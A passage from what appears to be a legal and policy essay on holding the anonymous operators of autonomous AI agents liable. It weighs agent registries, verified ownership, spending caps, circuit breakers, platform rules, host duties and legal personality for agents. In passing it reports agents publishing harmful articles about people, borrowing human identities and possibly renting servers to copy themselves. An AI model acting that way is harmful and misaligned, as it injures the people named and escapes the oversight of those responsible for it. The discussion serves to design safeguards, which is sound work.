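The choice between these approaches depends partly on whether careful people can prevent the harm. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is an adequate basis for liability when even reasonable care can't remove the risk. This problem is more serious for a careful operator whose agent does something bizarre than in cases like MJ Rathbun's, where the operator could have taken the obvious precaution of reading drafts before publication.

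### Would the proposed remedies work on someone anonymous?

One proposal is to make agents identify themselves. Allen and colleagues describe "Agent Cards", which list what an agent can do and where it comes from, and public registries that store such information on a blockchain. But the agent or its owner supplies the information, and a blockchain can prevent later changes to it without showing that it was true. People who want to stay hidden also have little reason to register.

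A platform could instead require every automated account to have a verified owner, whose name it would keep private unless a court asked for it. Hobbyists could then remain anonymous to the public, but people harmed by their agents could identify them through a court. This rule would be hard to enforce because an operator can pass an agent off as a person. To catch such operators, the platform might have to verify everyone, which would considerably reduce the privacy of people who have never run an agent. Even then, the game in Hu and Fangting suggests how an agent could borrow a human identity.

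Fail-safes can work even when nobody knows who the operator is. Allen and colleagues propose spending caps, limits on how often an agent can make payments, and "circuit breakers" that suspend its permissions when it behaves unusually. They prefer these measures to reputation systems because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. Lobstar Wilde had no spending cap. A circuit breaker for publishing could hold back any post that named a private person.

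Anyone who controls an agent's software can remove these limits, so the limits won't stop a determined person. They could still help a lot, because most of the operators in the known cases seem to have been careless or overconfident rather than malicious. Many people also keep the default settings. MJ Rathbun's soul document closely resembled a stock prompt from OpenClaw's guide, so a safer stock prompt might have produced a safer agent.

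Platform rules have a similar advantage because a site can remove a post or an account without identifying its owner. But they work only after somebody has noticed the harm, and only on that site. Matplotlib's rule against unsupervised AI contributions kept MJ Rathbun's code out of the library but couldn't stop the agent from publishing its article elsewhere online.

Model providers and hosts could do more, because many know who pays them and they can stop an agent wherever it posts. Governments could require them to accept complaints from strangers, trace the account responsible and suspend it while they investigate. Qu and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual patterns in how automated customers rent computers. A program that quickly rents many servers could be trying to copy itself.

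Under such duties, malicious complaints could get harmless agents suspended, and some customers would move to open-weight models. Duties on hosts would still cover most people who run the largest open models, but not those who run smaller ones at home. Making developers liable for everything people do with an open model might discourage them from releasing any, which would hurt the many people who use such models harmlessly.

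Qu and colleagues consider giving agents a limited legal personality, a little like a company's. Victims could then sue the agent and collect from its wallet or its required insurance. This might help if an agent with money caused harm and nobody could find its owner. But it would be useless against an agent with no money or insurance, and builders might use it to avoid liability by blaming the agent for harm they had caused. Qu and colleagues would therefore keep some liability for people who help to deploy an agent or profit from it, especially if they left out required safeguards.

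They doubt that any of this would stop everyone, because legal risk may not deter people who are anonymous, ideological or just curious. They think central control affects how common self-sovereign agents are, but not whether they exist. That is probably right, but how common the agents are matters a great deal. If they write insulting articles, halving releases roughly halves the harm. But when an agent could do irreversible damage, a single release might be enough to cause it, and suing the operator afterwards would help little.
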